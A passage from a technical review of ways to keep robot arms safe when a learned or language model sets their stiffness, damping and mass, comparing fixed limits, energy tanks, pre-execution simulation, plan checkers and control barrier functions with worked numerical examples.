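| Critical at every stiffness, range starting at 200 N/m | 0.20 s |
| Critical at every stiffness, range starting at 20 N/m | 0.40 s |

The last two rows differ because a lower minimum stiffness also means lower minimum damping, and so a smaller α. *Gaussian-Process-based Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2020) also notes that when damping is kept at a constant fraction of critical, the softest setting in the range determines α. An engineer who lowers the minimum stiffness to make the robot gentler should therefore tighten the rate limit too.

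Smoothing a change over a long time does not always satisfy the condition. The half-second filter described above takes almost nine times as long as the minimum of 0.058 seconds, yet it breaks the condition at the start, when it raises the stiffness at about 10,800 N/m per second. The limit at 200 N/m is 8,000 N/m per second. The filter raises the stiffness fastest when the stiffness is lowest, which is where the condition is strictest. Stretching the filter to about 0.7 seconds would satisfy the condition. So would a plain rate limit of 8,000 N/m per second, which would complete the change in 0.23 seconds (worked example).

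The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so an arm that breaks it may still be stable. It does not seem very restrictive, though. Kronander tested stiffness sequences from three earlier robot tasks (lighting a match, reaching through a narrow path and moving through a set point), and all three satisfied the condition, assuming critical damping.

In free motion, the claim is likely to hold for OmniVIC too, as long as something enforces a minimum damping. OmniVIC's model chooses the damping as well as the stiffness, so that minimum would have to be in the software. Without a filter, the stiffness would jump about once a second, and the condition does not cover jumps, but a second is a long time for an arm to settle. Suppose the effective mass is 5 kg and the damping is 24.5 N·s/m, the value Zhang and colleagues used with a stiffness of 300 N/m in a comparison run. The largest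 jump in the range, from 300 to 1,000 N/m, multiplies the energy in the spring by 3.3, but the arm loses well over 90% of its energy before the next jump (worked example).

### Push, hold and release

The main objection to fixed limits concerns contact. Suppose a person pushes the 5 kg arm 5 cm from its target and holds it there. At a stiffness of 200 N/m, this puts 0.25 J into the spring. The model then raises the stiffness to 2,000 N/m. The force on the person's hand grows from 10 N to 100 N, but the hand does not move, so it does no work. The spring now holds 2.5 J, and the robot's motors supplied the additional 2.25 J.

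When the person lets go, the arm gives back ten times the energy that the person put in. Without damping, it would reach 1 m/s. With critical damping for the higher stiffness, it would reach about 0.37 m/s, compared with 0.12 m/s if it had stayed soft. With the constant damping of 100 N·s/m from the earlier example, it would reach about 0.55 m/s.

A rate limit does not reduce the energy added, which is half the change in stiffness times the square of the displacement. The motors add the same 2.25 J whether the stiffness rises in 0.058 seconds or over a minute. Once the arm is back at its target, the spring is not stretched, so the model can lower the stiffness without removing any energy, and the cycle can repeat. The arm is therefore not passive, even though every value stays within its range and every change obeys the rate limit.

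This does not contradict Kronander and Billard, whose condition assumes that nothing is pushing on the arm. *Learning Variable Impedance Skills from Demonstrations with Passivity Guarantee* (2023) extends conditions of this kind to outside forces. In its formula, an energy-like quantity can grow at the rate F·(v + αx), whereas the physical power that a person supplies is F·v. While the person holds the arm still, F·v is zero, but with α = 20, F·(v + αx) is 10 W at the start of the hold and 100 W at the end (worked example). "Passivity" in the title therefore refers to this energy-like quantity rather than to the physical energy that must be limited to protect a person holding the arm.

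Kronander presents the same feature as an advantage. In one of his simulations, a constant force pushed the arm off its target at intervals. His controller applied the planned stiffness throughout, whereas an energy tank kept falling back to a lower stiffness, particularly during the pushes. He acknowledges that rising stiffness adds the most energy when the arm is far from its target. Keeping to the planned stiffness is useful to someone who wants the robot to finish a planned movement, but it can stiffen the arm at the wrong moment for someone leaning on it. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* instead ties the permitted rise in stiffness to the power the damper is absorbing at that instant. In the example that power is zero, so the stiffness could not rise until the arm moved.

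An obstacle can hold the arm back just as a person can. OmniVIC prompts the model to increase stiffness along the direction of motion when the robot has to overcome resistance. If a drawer sticks with the arm 5 cm short of its target, raising the stiffness from the bottom of the range to the top increases the stored energy from 0.375 J to 1.25 J, and that energy goes into the drawer when it comes loose (worked example). Increasing stiffness is sensible for the task, because friction kept the robot from closing a drawer at a constant 300 N/m. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026) describes a software layer that stiffens a robot under a learned policy, and adds an energy tank because varying stiffness is not passive in general.

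### How much a narrower range helps

Defenders of fixed limits can reply that each release is still bounded. The spring never holds more than half the maximum stiffness times the square of the displacement, a figure that can be calculated before the robot runs. Energy also need not accumulate when the cycle repeats. At critical damping, the stiff arm is back within 1 mm of its target after about 0.3 seconds. The damper has then absorbed almost all of one release before the next push begins, so the person faces a series of similar releases.

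Lowering the maximum stiffness reduces both the energy stored in the spring and the speed the arm can reach. With a maximum of 500 N/m instead of 2,000, the spring in the example holds 0.625 J, and the arm reaches 0.18 m/s at critical damping (worked example). Limiting the displacement reduces the energy even more effectively, because the energy depends on the square of the displacement. Chang and colleagues ended a run when the arm was more than 1 cm from its planned path, which at 2,000 N/m leaves at most 0.1 J in the spring. libiiwa also has a setting that aborts a movement when the arm strays too far. The 10 cm limit in its example would permit 25 J at the maximum stiffness of 5,000 N/m, so the stiffness and displacement limits need to be chosen together, but both are still fixed numbers that an engineer can audit.

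This reply seems good enough for a light arm with a narrow range and a tight limit on displacement. It is weaker when the task needs both ends of a wide range. In Kronander's match-lighting experiment, a robot with constant high stiffness usually broke the match, and one with low stiffness in its elbow joint usually missed the box. Each setting succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts. The robot succeeded in 17 of 20 when its elbow was stiff on the approach and soft during the strike. A range narrow enough to make every release harmless could rule out that sequence, even if the robot stiffened only while the arm was at its target, where stiffening adds no energy.

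## The case for limiting the energy that a change can add

Raising the 5 kg arm's stiffness from 200 to 2,000 N/m adds no energy if the arm is at its target, but adds 2.25 J if somebody is holding it 5 cm away. Fixed limits treat the two cases alike. With an energy limit, the software calculates at each update how much energy the requested change would add, and reduces the change if that amount exceeds the energy left in a running account. Like a fixed range, an energy limit works with any model and needs no description of the surroundings.

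### How an energy tank works

This account usually takes the form of an energy tank, an idea Duindam and Stramigioli proposed in 2004. Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi applied it to changes of stiffness in *A Tank-Based Approach to Impedance Control with Variable Stiffness* (2013). Their example was a robot that copies a surgeon pushing a needle into the body, with a different stiffness for each layer of tissue. They tested the method in simulation and on a seven-joint arm.

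A tank is only a number in the controller's memory. The software adds to it some or all of the energy that the damper removes, and deducts at least as much as a change of gain would add to the arm. The damped energy is lost rather than stored, so the motors supply the energy for the stiffer spring. The tank only keeps them from adding more than its starting amount plus the energy the damper has already removed.

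*A Passivity-based Approach for Variable Stiffness Control with Dynamical Systems* (Michel, Saveriano and Lee, 2023) proves passivity for a tank of this kind by adding the tank's energy to the arm's and tracking the total. The tank gains no more energy than the damper removes from the arm, and it loses at least as much as the controller adds. The total can therefore rise only when something outside does work on the arm.

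Limiting energy with a tank requires a rule for when the tank is empty. Michel and colleagues switch off the forces that could add energy and leave a weak spring of fixed stiffness, which still pulls the arm to its target. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) describes a blunter rule, which disconnects the controller from the robot once the tank falls to a small minimum.

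### Limiting the flow as well as the total

A tank limits how much energy the controller can add but not how quickly, so one holding 6 J could release all of it within milliseconds. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) therefore also cap the rate of flow in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*. They put a passivity layer between a Franka arm and a policy that had learned by trial and error to navigate a maze by touch. The policy chose each movement and two stiffness values between 300 and 1,000 N/m. The tank started with 6 J, and the layer allowed at most 0.5 W to flow from it to the arm. If the flow would have exceeded that, the layer scaled the joint torques down in proportion.

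The energy in this tank falls by the work that the spring does on the arm, and rises when something pushes the arm against the spring. Stiffening a stationary arm takes nothing from the tank at first, because a force does no work without motion. The spring draws energy when the arm starts to move, and the flow limit then acts. Suppose somebody holds the 5 kg arm 5 cm from its target at 2,000 N/m and lets go. Without damping or a flow limit, it would reach 1 m/s. If the spring can deliver no more than 0.5 W, the arm needs at least 0.3 seconds to get back and arrives at no more than 0.25 m/s, with about 0.15 J of kinetic energy (worked example).

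If passivity means never giving out more energy than the system received or stored, a limit on the total energy is enough to ensure it. Zhang, Solak and colleagues present the flow limit as a condition for passivity, but it guards against a different danger, that a permitted amount of energy arrives all at once. That danger seems more pressing for a person standing next to the arm.

Imposing the flow limit during training lowered the success rate. Policies trained with an 8 J budget succeeded in 99% of test runs, and adding a limit of 0.7 W reduced this to 62%, although the results varied widely between training runs. Adding the layer only at runtime did much less harm. A policy trained without any energy limits still got through the simulated maze almost every time, but it used up its tank faster than the policies trained with a budget. A language model that picks gains from a prompt probably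 resembles that policy, because nobody has trained it to save energy either.

### PaCo-VLA's shield, step by step

PaCo-VLA's shield checks the proposed mass, damping and stiffness 250 times a second in six directions, three linear and three rotational. Cao and colleagues send every proposal through it, whether it comes from the trained model, a random generator or the recovery routine.

The software first clips each value to its range. The default ranges are 0.1 to 10 for mass, 5 to 500 for damping and 0 to 2,000 for stiffness, presumably in kg, N·s/m and N/m.

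It then checks that the damping can support any rise in mass. Raising M while the arm moves adds energy at the rate ½(dM/dt)·v², while the damper removes D·v². In each direction, the software therefore requires

2D − (M − M₀)/T ≥ 2d

where M₀ is the mass from the previous step, T is the sampling period and d is a margin, 2 by default. If the condition fails, the software raises D as far as the range allows, and if that isn't enough, it reduces the rise in M. Going from 5 to 6 kg in one step, for example, requires a damping of at least 127 N·s/m. Going from 5 to 10 kg would require 627, which is out of range, so the software sets the damping to 500 and lets the mass rise only to about 9 kg (worked example). Stiffness plays no part in this check.

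In the third step, the software adds the energy that the damper has removed since the last update, T·D·v², to the tank, which can hold at most 20 J. For example, at a speed of 0.1 m/s and a damping of 63 N·s/m, the tank gains 0.63 J per second.

The software next works out what the proposed change would cost. It takes the rises in mass and stiffness, ignores the falls, and adds up

A = ½·ΔM·v̄² + ½·ΔK·x̄²

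over the six directions. Here v̄ and x̄ are upper bounds on speed and displacement, which Cao and colleagues call envelopes. Using bounds instead of the measured values makes the charge err on the high side.

Finally, it multiplies A by a charge factor of 1.2 and compares the result with the tank's level E, of which it must leave a floor of 0.5 J. If the tank can cover the charge, the whole change goes through. Otherwise the software applies only the fraction

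β = (E − 0.5)/(1.2·A)

and deducts 1.2·β·A. The same β applies to mass, damping and stiffness in all six directions.

PaCo-VLA's tank has no flow limit. As long as it holds enough energy, the stiffness can jump from 200 to 2,000 N/m in a single 4 ms step, and the tank does not slow a release that follows.

### What the theorem guarantees

Cao and colleagues prove that, whatever the model proposes, the applied gains stay within their ranges and meet the damping condition, and the tank stays between 0.5 and 20 J. They also prove that in every step

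S − S₀ ≤ F·v·T + ε

where S is the energy of the virtual mass and spring plus the tank's level, S₀ is its value one step earlier, F·v·T is the work done by the outside force, and ε is an allowance for numerical error.

The proof splits each step into two parts. In the first, the gains stay fixed. The energy in the mass and spring rises by at most the outside work, F·v·T, minus the energy the damper removed, plus ε. The tank gains at most the energy the damper removed, so the total energy in the mass, spring and tank rises by at most F·v·T + ε. In the second part, the gains change. This adds at most β·A to the mass and spring, while the tank loses 1.2·β·A, so the total does not rise further. The scaled gains still satisfy the ranges and the damping condition because they lie on a straight line between the old gains and the checked ones, which both satisfy them.

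Adding up the steps gives a limit for a whole task. The arm can give out no more energy than it received, plus what its mass and spring held at the start, plus 9.5 J from the tank, plus the accumulated ε. For this, the proof assumes that:

- the six directions do not affect one another
- the gains stay constant within each step, and all measurements and proposals are finite numbers
- the lowest permitted damping is at least d, which the defaults satisfy
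- displacement and speed never exceed their envelopes
- with the gains unchanged, the software's calculation of the motion obeys the energy balance in the first half of the proof, to within ε.

The velocity in the theorem is relative to the target, which affects what counts as outside work. Suppose the arm is resting against a wall and its target moves 5 cm into the wall. At a constant 2,000 N/m, the spring gains 2.5 J, but nothing is deducted from the tank (worked example). The formula treats that energy as supplied through the contact, although the wall has not moved and so has done no work. The tank therefore limits the energy added by changes of gain, but not the energy added by a badly placed target. The layer by Zhang, Solak and colleagues limits both, because it deducts all the work that the spring does once the arm comes free.

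### The check with adversarial proposals

Cao and colleagues tested the shield with 1,000 adversarial proposals per test condition. No applied setting broke the damping condition with the projection onto permitted values, compared with 50.5% without it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The test counted only violations of the damping condition, which involves mass and damping but not stiffness or the tank. The software forces every setting to meet that condition, so a violation would have revealed a programming error, not a gap in the method. The 50.5% depends on how the team drew its proposals. If about half of them increased the mass, and most of the increases were large for a 4 ms step, one would expect a figure near half.

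In a separate comparison on simulated connector insertion, with 192 trials per controller, PaCo-VLA and five conventional controllers all had zero violations. One of the five used fixed gains, so its mass never rose and it could hardly have violated the condition. A more informative test would command sudden increases in stiffness while the arm is held away from its target, and measure the energy released at the contact.

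### What the tank does while a person holds the arm

The push-and-hold case shows why a tank is useful in addition to a fixed range. The example uses PaCo-VLA's defaults, which are a starting level of 10 J, a floor of 0.5 J and a charge factor of 1.2. Cao and colleagues list no default for the displacement envelope, so the example assumes 5 cm. A person holds the arm still while the model repeatedly raises the stiffness from 200 to 2,000 N/m and lowers it again. Each full rise adds 2.25 J and, with the charge factor, draws 2.7 J from the tank. Lowering the stiffness neither drains nor refills the tank, and because the arm isn't moving, damping doesn't refill it either.

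| Rise | Tank before | Share of the rise applied | Stiffness reached | Tank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 J | 100% | 2,000 N/m | 7.3 J |
| Second | 7.3 J | 100% | 2,000 N/m | 4.6 J |
| Third | 4.6 J | 100% | 2,000 N/m | 1.9 J |
| Fourth | 1.9 J | 52% | 1,133 N/m | 0.5 J |
| Fifth and later | 0.5 J | 0% | 200 N/m | 0.5 J |

A fixed range would have allowed all of these rises. But the tank also allows the first three in full, and a person who lets go after any of them faces the same 2.5 J release as before. At these settings, the fixed range and the 5 cm displacement cap the size of a single release, but the tank does not. The tank would have to start below 3.2 J to cut the first rise.

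If the person lets go after every rise, the damper absorbs the 2.5 J as the arm returns and the software adds that amount back to the tank, so a full cycle drains only 0.2 J from the tank. The model could repeat the cycle about 35 times before the tank ran too low to allow a full rise, and more if one counts the damping energy from each push. This is consistent with passivity, since the energy ended up in the damper. If the person's other hand is in the way, some of the energy goes into the hand, and the tank gets that much less back.

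The energy accounting can also be too strict. While the person holds the arm still, lowering the stiffness removes the 2.25 J that raising it added to the spring. After four cycles the tank is empty, even though the spring has no more energy than it had at the start.

### One factor for every direction

An empty tank can block a softer setting as well as a stiffer one. Suppose the tank is at its floor and the model outputs two changes at once. One lowers the sideways stiffness from 2,000 to 200 N/m, where somebody is leaning on the arm, and the other raises the vertical stiffness from 200 to 2,000 N/m. The vertical rise makes A positive, and with no energy available, β is zero. Because β multiplies the whole change, the sideways stiffness stays at 2,000 N/m, and the person, 5 cm from the target, still feels 100 N instead of 10 N. With 1.9 J in the tank, β would be 52% and the force would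 drop only to about 53 N (worked example). An increase in damping would be blocked in the same way.

PaCo-VLA's separate force monitor would probably intervene at such forces. Its recovery setting lowers the stiffness without raising the mass, so A is zero and the change is allowed even when the tank is empty. Still, it seems unwise to let a request for more stiffness in one direction block a reduction in another.

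The proof doesn't require it either. The software could apply every decrease in mass or stiffness, and every damping value, in full, and use β only for the increases. The decreases remove energy, and a smaller increase in mass needs less damping, so both halves of the argument still hold. Cao and colleagues do not discuss this variant. Its drawback is that the stiffness in different directions would no longer keep the proportions the model set.

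The layer by Zhang, Solak and colleagues has a similar problem. As written, their rule freezes the stiffness at its last value when the tank is empty, which would also block a request to soften.

### Doing without saved energy

*Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control*, a paper from the Technical University of Munich and the German Aerospace Center, sets an energy limit that depends only on what the damper is absorbing at that instant, so it doesn't need a reserve of energy stored earlier. The paper offers two ways to enforce the limit. One slows the rise in stiffness. The other accepts the requested stiffness but reduces the stretch that the spring acts on, as though a lever sat between the spring and the arm.

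In a single direction, the two methods give the same result. In a worked example of the push-and-hold case, the first method keeps the stiffness at 200 N/m. The second allows 2,000 N/m but cuts the effective stretch from 5 cm to 1.6 cm. The spring then pulls with about 32 N, the lever reduces this to 10 N at the arm, and the stored energy remains 0.25 J.

The lever method and the slower rise in stiffness have different effects when several directions are involved. The team varied the stiffness in one direction between 200 and 1,200 N/m, kept it at 2,000 N/m in another, and applied a constant push in both. With the lever method, the arm moved further in the direction with constant stiffness, because the method scales the stiffness in all directions by the same factor. Slowing the rise did not affect that direction. The team recommends the lever method where the proportions between directions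 matter, and the slower rise where the unchanged directions must stay stiff.

On a real arm pressing against a hard surface, a sudden jump in the requested stiffness had no effect for about two seconds and then came in gradually. Over ten repetitions, passivity violations added about 0.016 J with either method, compared with 1.75 J without protection and 1.17 J with an energy tank. The tank's figure is higher partly because the team counted every moment when the arm's energy rose faster than the outside supplied it, which happens by design when a tank releases stored energy. A clearer fault is that the spring switched on and off at high frequency when the tank ran low.

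Dinc and colleagues also avoid a tank, but they add a second way to offset a rise in stiffness. In one direction, their condition is

½·(dM/dt)·v² + ½·(dK/dt)·x² ≤ D·v²

If the virtual mass falls, the first term is negative, so the stiffness can rise faster. An optimiser runs a thousand times a second to find the rates of change for mass and stiffness that are closest to the requested rates while satisfying the condition. It is weighted towards changing the mass. The damping stays critical throughout.

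The team tested this on a Kinova arm with a stiffness that switched almost instantly between 400 and 600 N/m, and compared it with the energy tank of Ferraguti and colleagues. The tank ran out of energy after about 15 seconds and did not refill enough between pulses, so the controller had to reduce the stiffness after that. The optimiser followed the pulses throughout. In a simulation, the same pulses violated Kronander and Billard's condition whenever the mass was above 1.5 kg. Energy methods can therefore allow abrupt changes that a limit based only on the gains would block.

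The result is useful, but the 15 seconds applies to only one setting, because how long a tank lasts depends on how full it is at the start. A tank that loses energy with every pulse would still run out eventually. Reducing the virtual mass also frees only a limited amount of energy. As a worked example, suppose an arm with a virtual mass of 3 kg moves at 0.2 m/s. Reducing the mass to its minimum of 0.3 kg frees 0.054 J, which covers a stiffness increase of 200 N/m only within 2.3 cm of the target. The damper has to cover the rest, and restoring the mass later takes energy again.

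Both terms that can offset a rise in stiffness contain v². When a person holds the arm still away from its target, both terms are zero, so the stiffness cannot rise at all. In that situation, Dinc and colleagues' method and the shared-control method behave alike, and both are stricter than a well-filled energy tank. The robot in the Kinova tests followed a moving target, so it was usually moving, which left some room for the stiffness to rise. Dinc and colleagues' method also requires measuring the outside force.

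Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ultimate Passivity* that requiring passivity at every moment sacrifices too much performance. They let the energy account go negative, down to a fixed limit, as long as it ends up non-negative in the long run. However, two systems with this weaker property may lose it when they touch, so it lacks the main advantage of passivity for a robot whose next contact is unknown.

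### How much energy to start with

The starting level largely determines what an energy tank does, and the field has no agreed way to choose it. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (2022), which Cao and colleagues cite for their tank, still treats the relation between passivity, safety and performance as a subject for discussion. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* says that a high enough starting level ensures formal passivity, but that people often treat the implications of that choice naively.

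If the gain changes in a task add 8 J in total, a tank that starts with 20 J never intervenes. The robot moves exactly as it would without a tank, yet it still counts as passive under the proof. A claim of passivity therefore means little without the amount of energy it allows, and published amounts differ by a factor of 150. The speeds in the table are worked examples that assume all of the energy goes into moving the 5 kg arm, which other limits may prevent.

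| Method | Energy available | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | 30 at the start, presumably in joules | 3.5 m/s |
| Cao and colleagues | 10 J at the start, 20 J at most | 2.0 m/s at the start |
| Zhang, Solak and colleagues | 6 J, at no more than 0.5 W | 1.5 m/s |
| Tank used for comparison in *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* | 1 J | 0.6 m/s |
| That paper's own method, for robots working alone | 0.2 J, at no more than 0.3 W | 0.3 m/s |

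If the tank starts empty and the arm is at rest with its spring switched off, damping supplies no energy to switch the spring on, so a robot working alone would never start moving. The shared-control team added its 0.2 J for this reason. Zhang, Solak and colleagues found their range of 4 to 10 J through preliminary trials. Lower limits made the task too hard, and higher ones had little effect on what the policy learned. Such trials are a sensible way to tune a tank for one task, but they select for task success and do not show that 4 J is safe for a person.

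Engineers also have to decide how long saved energy should last. At 0.63 J per second, PaCo-VLA's tank would go from 10 to 20 J in about 16 seconds of ordinary motion (worked example). The tank therefore allows the most energy to be added after a long stretch of free movement, which is often just before contact. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* warns that energy saved this way could later cause "quite violent and unexpected robot motions". Michel and colleagues add a leak to drain the tank. At the target, their tank would fall from 30 to below 1 in a little over 3 seconds, but far from the target it loses only about 5% per second (worked example), so it would still be well filled if an obstacle stopped the arm halfway. Guo and colleagues describe a related method for limiting force that discards old saved energy because it had caused oscillations, though discarding it somewhat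 reduces performance.

The case for a small energy tank seems stronger when a language model sets the gains. An engineer who knows the planned sequence of gains can add up the energy it needs and fill the tank to match, but this isn't possible when a model may output any gains within its range. A more practical approach is to start from the energy that one change may safely add. In a worked example where that is 0.25 J, PaCo-VLA's charging rule sets both the tank's starting level and its maximum at 0.8 J (0.5 J for the floor and 0.3 J for the charge). With the arm at rest 5 cm from its target, this allows stiffness to rise from 200 to 400 N/m. At 1 cm, the full rise to 2,000 N/m adds only 0.09 J and is allowed, provided that the software sets the envelope from the measured displacement instead of always assuming 5 cm.

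## The case for checking values against a model of the robot

On the third view, whether a stiffness is safe depends on the robot's present state and task, so the software has to predict what the robot will do with it. Even a well-chosen energy tank does not account for a shelf 3 cm from the arm or the load in the gripper.

*Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control* (2022) gives the example of a robot carrying a heavy object, which requires high stiffness. If the robot drops the object, the stiff arm could spring back violently. But a softer arm carrying the same load can spring back faster. Suppose the 5 kg arm carries a 2 kg object, which weighs about 20 N. The arm sags 1 cm below its target at 2,000 N/m and 10 cm at 200 N/m. If it drops the object and has no damping, the stiff arm passes its target at 0.2 m/s and the soft arm at 0.63 m/s (worked example). The stiff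 arm is faster when both start from the same displacement, such as when a person holds them 5 cm from their targets. A short calculation with the arm's mass and load can distinguish these cases, which a limit on stiffness alone can't do.

### Simulating a change before using it

The safest time to make such a prediction is before the new value reaches the machine. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, do this for production lines in which motorised rollers pull a long sheet of material, such as film for flexible electronics. This isn't robotics, but the problem is the same. A language model proposes new gains for a controller, and bad ones could wrinkle or damage the sheet. Before the line uses a proposal, software simulates it and applies three tests:

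- **Actuator limits:** the motor torques and their rates of change stay within set limits throughout the run.
- **Improvement:** a combined score for tracking error, overshoot and settling time is better than the current controller's.
- **Robustness:** the largest deviation from the reference stays within a tolerance, even for the worst combination of errors in the model's parameters up to a given size.

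If a proposal fails any of these, the language model has to revise it.

In one trial, the required tension in one section of the sheet jumped from 20 to 44 N, and the typical tension error (root mean square) fell from 2.36 to 1.04 N after two changes of gains. In another, the line sped up tenfold, and three changes reduced the error from 1.67 to 0.29 N. Model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly plans ahead with a model, had errors of 1.62 and 1.01 N in the same two trials. Li and colleagues had deliberately made the simulation inaccurate, for example by setting friction a third too low.

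These results are better evidence about tuning than about safety. The "real" machine in the trials was a second simulation, although the abstract mentions a lab-scale system, and hardware trials are future work. Li and colleagues also don't report how many proposals the tests rejected. If the language model never proposed anything dangerous, the results would have looked much the same without the tests.

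An engineer would have to change the improvement test before using it on a robot arm. The score combines newtons, seconds and percentages without weighting them, so the largest number dominates. In the initial simulations, the chosen controller had an error of 0.38 N, a settling time of 1.6 seconds and an overshoot of 16.3%. If overshoot enters the score as a percentage, a proposal that tripled the error but cut the overshoot to 16.0% would count as an improvement (worked example). The test can also reject the safer value, because the right change when an arm is pressing on somebody is usually to soften it, which makes the tracking worse.

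The simulation also has to include the events that make a setting dangerous. If the arm stiffens while a person holds it away from its target, the simulation shows the danger only if the simulated person lets go. The robustness test varies the robot's properties, but when a robot is in contact with people, their actions matter at least as much.

Simulating many possibilities takes time. A computer can simulate one second of a single mass on a spring in well under a millisecond, but trying every combination of five values for each of six uncertain quantities requires 15,625 simulations (worked example). There is time to run them between production runs, but it is harder when new gains arrive every second and the arm is already touching something.

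### What plan checkers verify

Other teams check the robot's plan. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which examines a command before a language model turns it into robot code. A language model first lists possible hazards, and software matches them to human-written templates. SafeGate then uses fixed rules to accept the command, reject it or ask the user for more information.

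The software assembles a contract from the templates for each accepted command. Some of its conditions must hold throughout the task, some must hold before a particular action, and others stop the robot if they become true. Before the robot moves, the software steps through the plan and checks the contract at every step with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. A monitor checks the contract again during the run.

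Obi and colleagues tested the accept-or-reject decision on 230 commands. SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. Two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, accepted 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o alone also accepted no unsafe commands, but it accepted only 43 of the safe ones. SafeGate did less well on the 47 ambiguous commands, asking for clarification on only 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. The team reports only qualitative robot trials for the contracts and the monitor.

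These checks do not cover the gains. The plan checker tracks where the robot, objects and people are, what the robot is holding, which objects are hot or sharp, and which doors or devices are open or on. It does not track force, stiffness or damping, so it gives the same result for a plan to hand somebody a cup at 200 N/m as at 2,000 N/m. The monitor checks conditions only before and after each action, but the gains can change many times in between.

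VeBot, which Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, also checks the numbers in a program. The language model can use only a small set of commands, and VeBot checks each command's arguments and whether the surroundings allow it. For example, it blocks a command to move the robot forward 3 m if there is less than 2 m of free space. None of the commands that Nie and colleagues list sets stiffness or damping.

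Either system could be extended to cover gains. For example, a SafeGate contract could require a lower maximum stiffness whenever a person is within reach. The controller's limit would still be a fixed range, but the plan checker would select which range applies.

### Barrier functions and Safe OnGO-VIC

A control barrier function brings the prediction into the control loop. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, such as the remaining distance to a shelf. The software then requires

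dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. With γ = 2 per second, an arm 4 cm from the shelf may approach at 8 cm/s, and one 1 cm away at 2 cm/s (worked example). As long as the condition holds, the arm can get closer and closer to the edge but never cross it.

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Online Gain Optimization for Variable Impedance Control*, apply this idea to gains. Their method, Safe OnGO-VIC, adjusts stiffness, damping and virtual mass to keep the arm inside a region. Gains affect the arm's acceleration, not its present speed, so the team applies the condition twice, once to h and once to dh/dt + γh. For an arm moving along a line towards an edge at distance b from its target, this gives

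(F − D·v − K·x)/M ≤ γ²(b − x) − 2γv

The left side is the acceleration that the gains will produce, and the right side is the most that the barrier allows.

In a worked example, the edge is at 5 cm and γ is 10 per second. A person pushes the 5 kg arm outwards with 30 N, and it passes the 4 cm mark at 0.1 m/s. The barrier requires the arm to slow down at a rate of at least 1 m/s² at that point. With a stiffness of 200 N/m and damping of 63 N·s/m, it would instead speed up at about 3 m/s². The software therefore has to change the stiffness, the damping or both. If it changed only the stiffness, it would have to raise it to about 720 N/m.

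The software solves this problem 125 times a second, looking for gains that satisfy the barrier with the least change from a preferred set. Every three seconds, a slower optimisation uses recent force measurements to choose a preferred set that should make the motion smooth. A language model's proposal could serve as the preferred set instead. The software would apply the proposal unchanged where it was safe and correct it only near the edge of the safe region.

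Wang and colleagues tested the barrier on a six-joint FANUC arm that picked up an object from a shelf while a person pushed the arm in different directions. When the person dragged it towards the edge of the permitted region, the gains changed and the arm stayed inside, whereas it left the region when the gains were constant. This is good evidence that the method can work on real hardware, but the team doesn't say how often it repeated the test, so the failure rate is unknown.

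A separate experiment gives some idea of the effect of bad starting gains. The team chose the gains at random and had the arm touch plastic, metal and wooden boards. The arm hit the board hard and oscillated until the slower optimisation first updated the gains. It then settled within 1.4 to 2.5 seconds, compared with 10 to 17 seconds for an existing adaptive method. A position barrier could not have prevented the hard first contact, because the task required the arm to touch the board.

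The method requires every gain to be positive but sets no maximum. Suppose a person pushes with 50 N and the 5 kg arm comes to rest at the 5 cm edge. The spring needs a stiffness of 1,000 N/m to balance the push. The optimiser measures changes in D/M, K/M and 1/M, and the smallest change by that measure is to raise the virtual mass from 5 to 25 kg. Stiffness and damping rise fivefold with it, to 1,000 N/m and 316 N·s/m (worked example). The arm stays in place, but an engineer who had planned for a light, soft arm would probably be surprised by these values.

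In this state, the arm pushes back exactly as hard as the person pushes. That is useful if there is a glass shelf behind the edge, but not if the person is trying to push the arm away to free a trapped hand. When the person lets go, the measured force falls to zero and the soft gains satisfy the barrier again, so the software can restore them at the next update, 8 milliseconds later. If the language model had set the high stiffness, the arm would have kept it and sprung back at that stiffness.

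### When no gains are safe

Changing gains can't always keep the arm inside the region. If the arm is at rest on the edge and a vision-language-action model places the target 2 cm beyond it, the spring pulls the arm out of the region, and every positive stiffness breaks the barrier condition (worked example). Wang and colleagues don't explain what their software does when no gains satisfy this condition.

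An engineer can avoid this problem by limiting the joint torques. The language model's gains then produce a requested torque, and software alters that torque when the robot gets too close to a limit. *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (2026) takes this approach. Its barriers are inactive in the middle of the permitted region, where the arm follows the spring-damper equation.

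*Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limits torques using a stricter definition of safety. A state, meaning the positions and speeds of all the joints, is viable if some sequence of permitted accelerations can keep the robot within its limits forever. An arm that is about to hit something may not have broken any limit yet, but its state is no longer viable if it can't stop in time. An arm that passes its target at 1 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s² needs 5 cm to stop, so it can't stop before an obstacle 4 cm beyond the target (worked example).

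To find states in which the robot might collide with itself, the team simulated 3 million emergency stops and labelled each as safe or unsafe. They trained a neural network on the results, and it classified 99.27% of the test states correctly, including 99.74% of the viable ones. The more dangerous error is to call a state viable when it isn't. If the test set was evenly split between viable and non-viable states, this error works out to about 1.2% of the non-viable states. The "forever" guarantee therefore applies to the exact viable set, not to the network's approximation of it.

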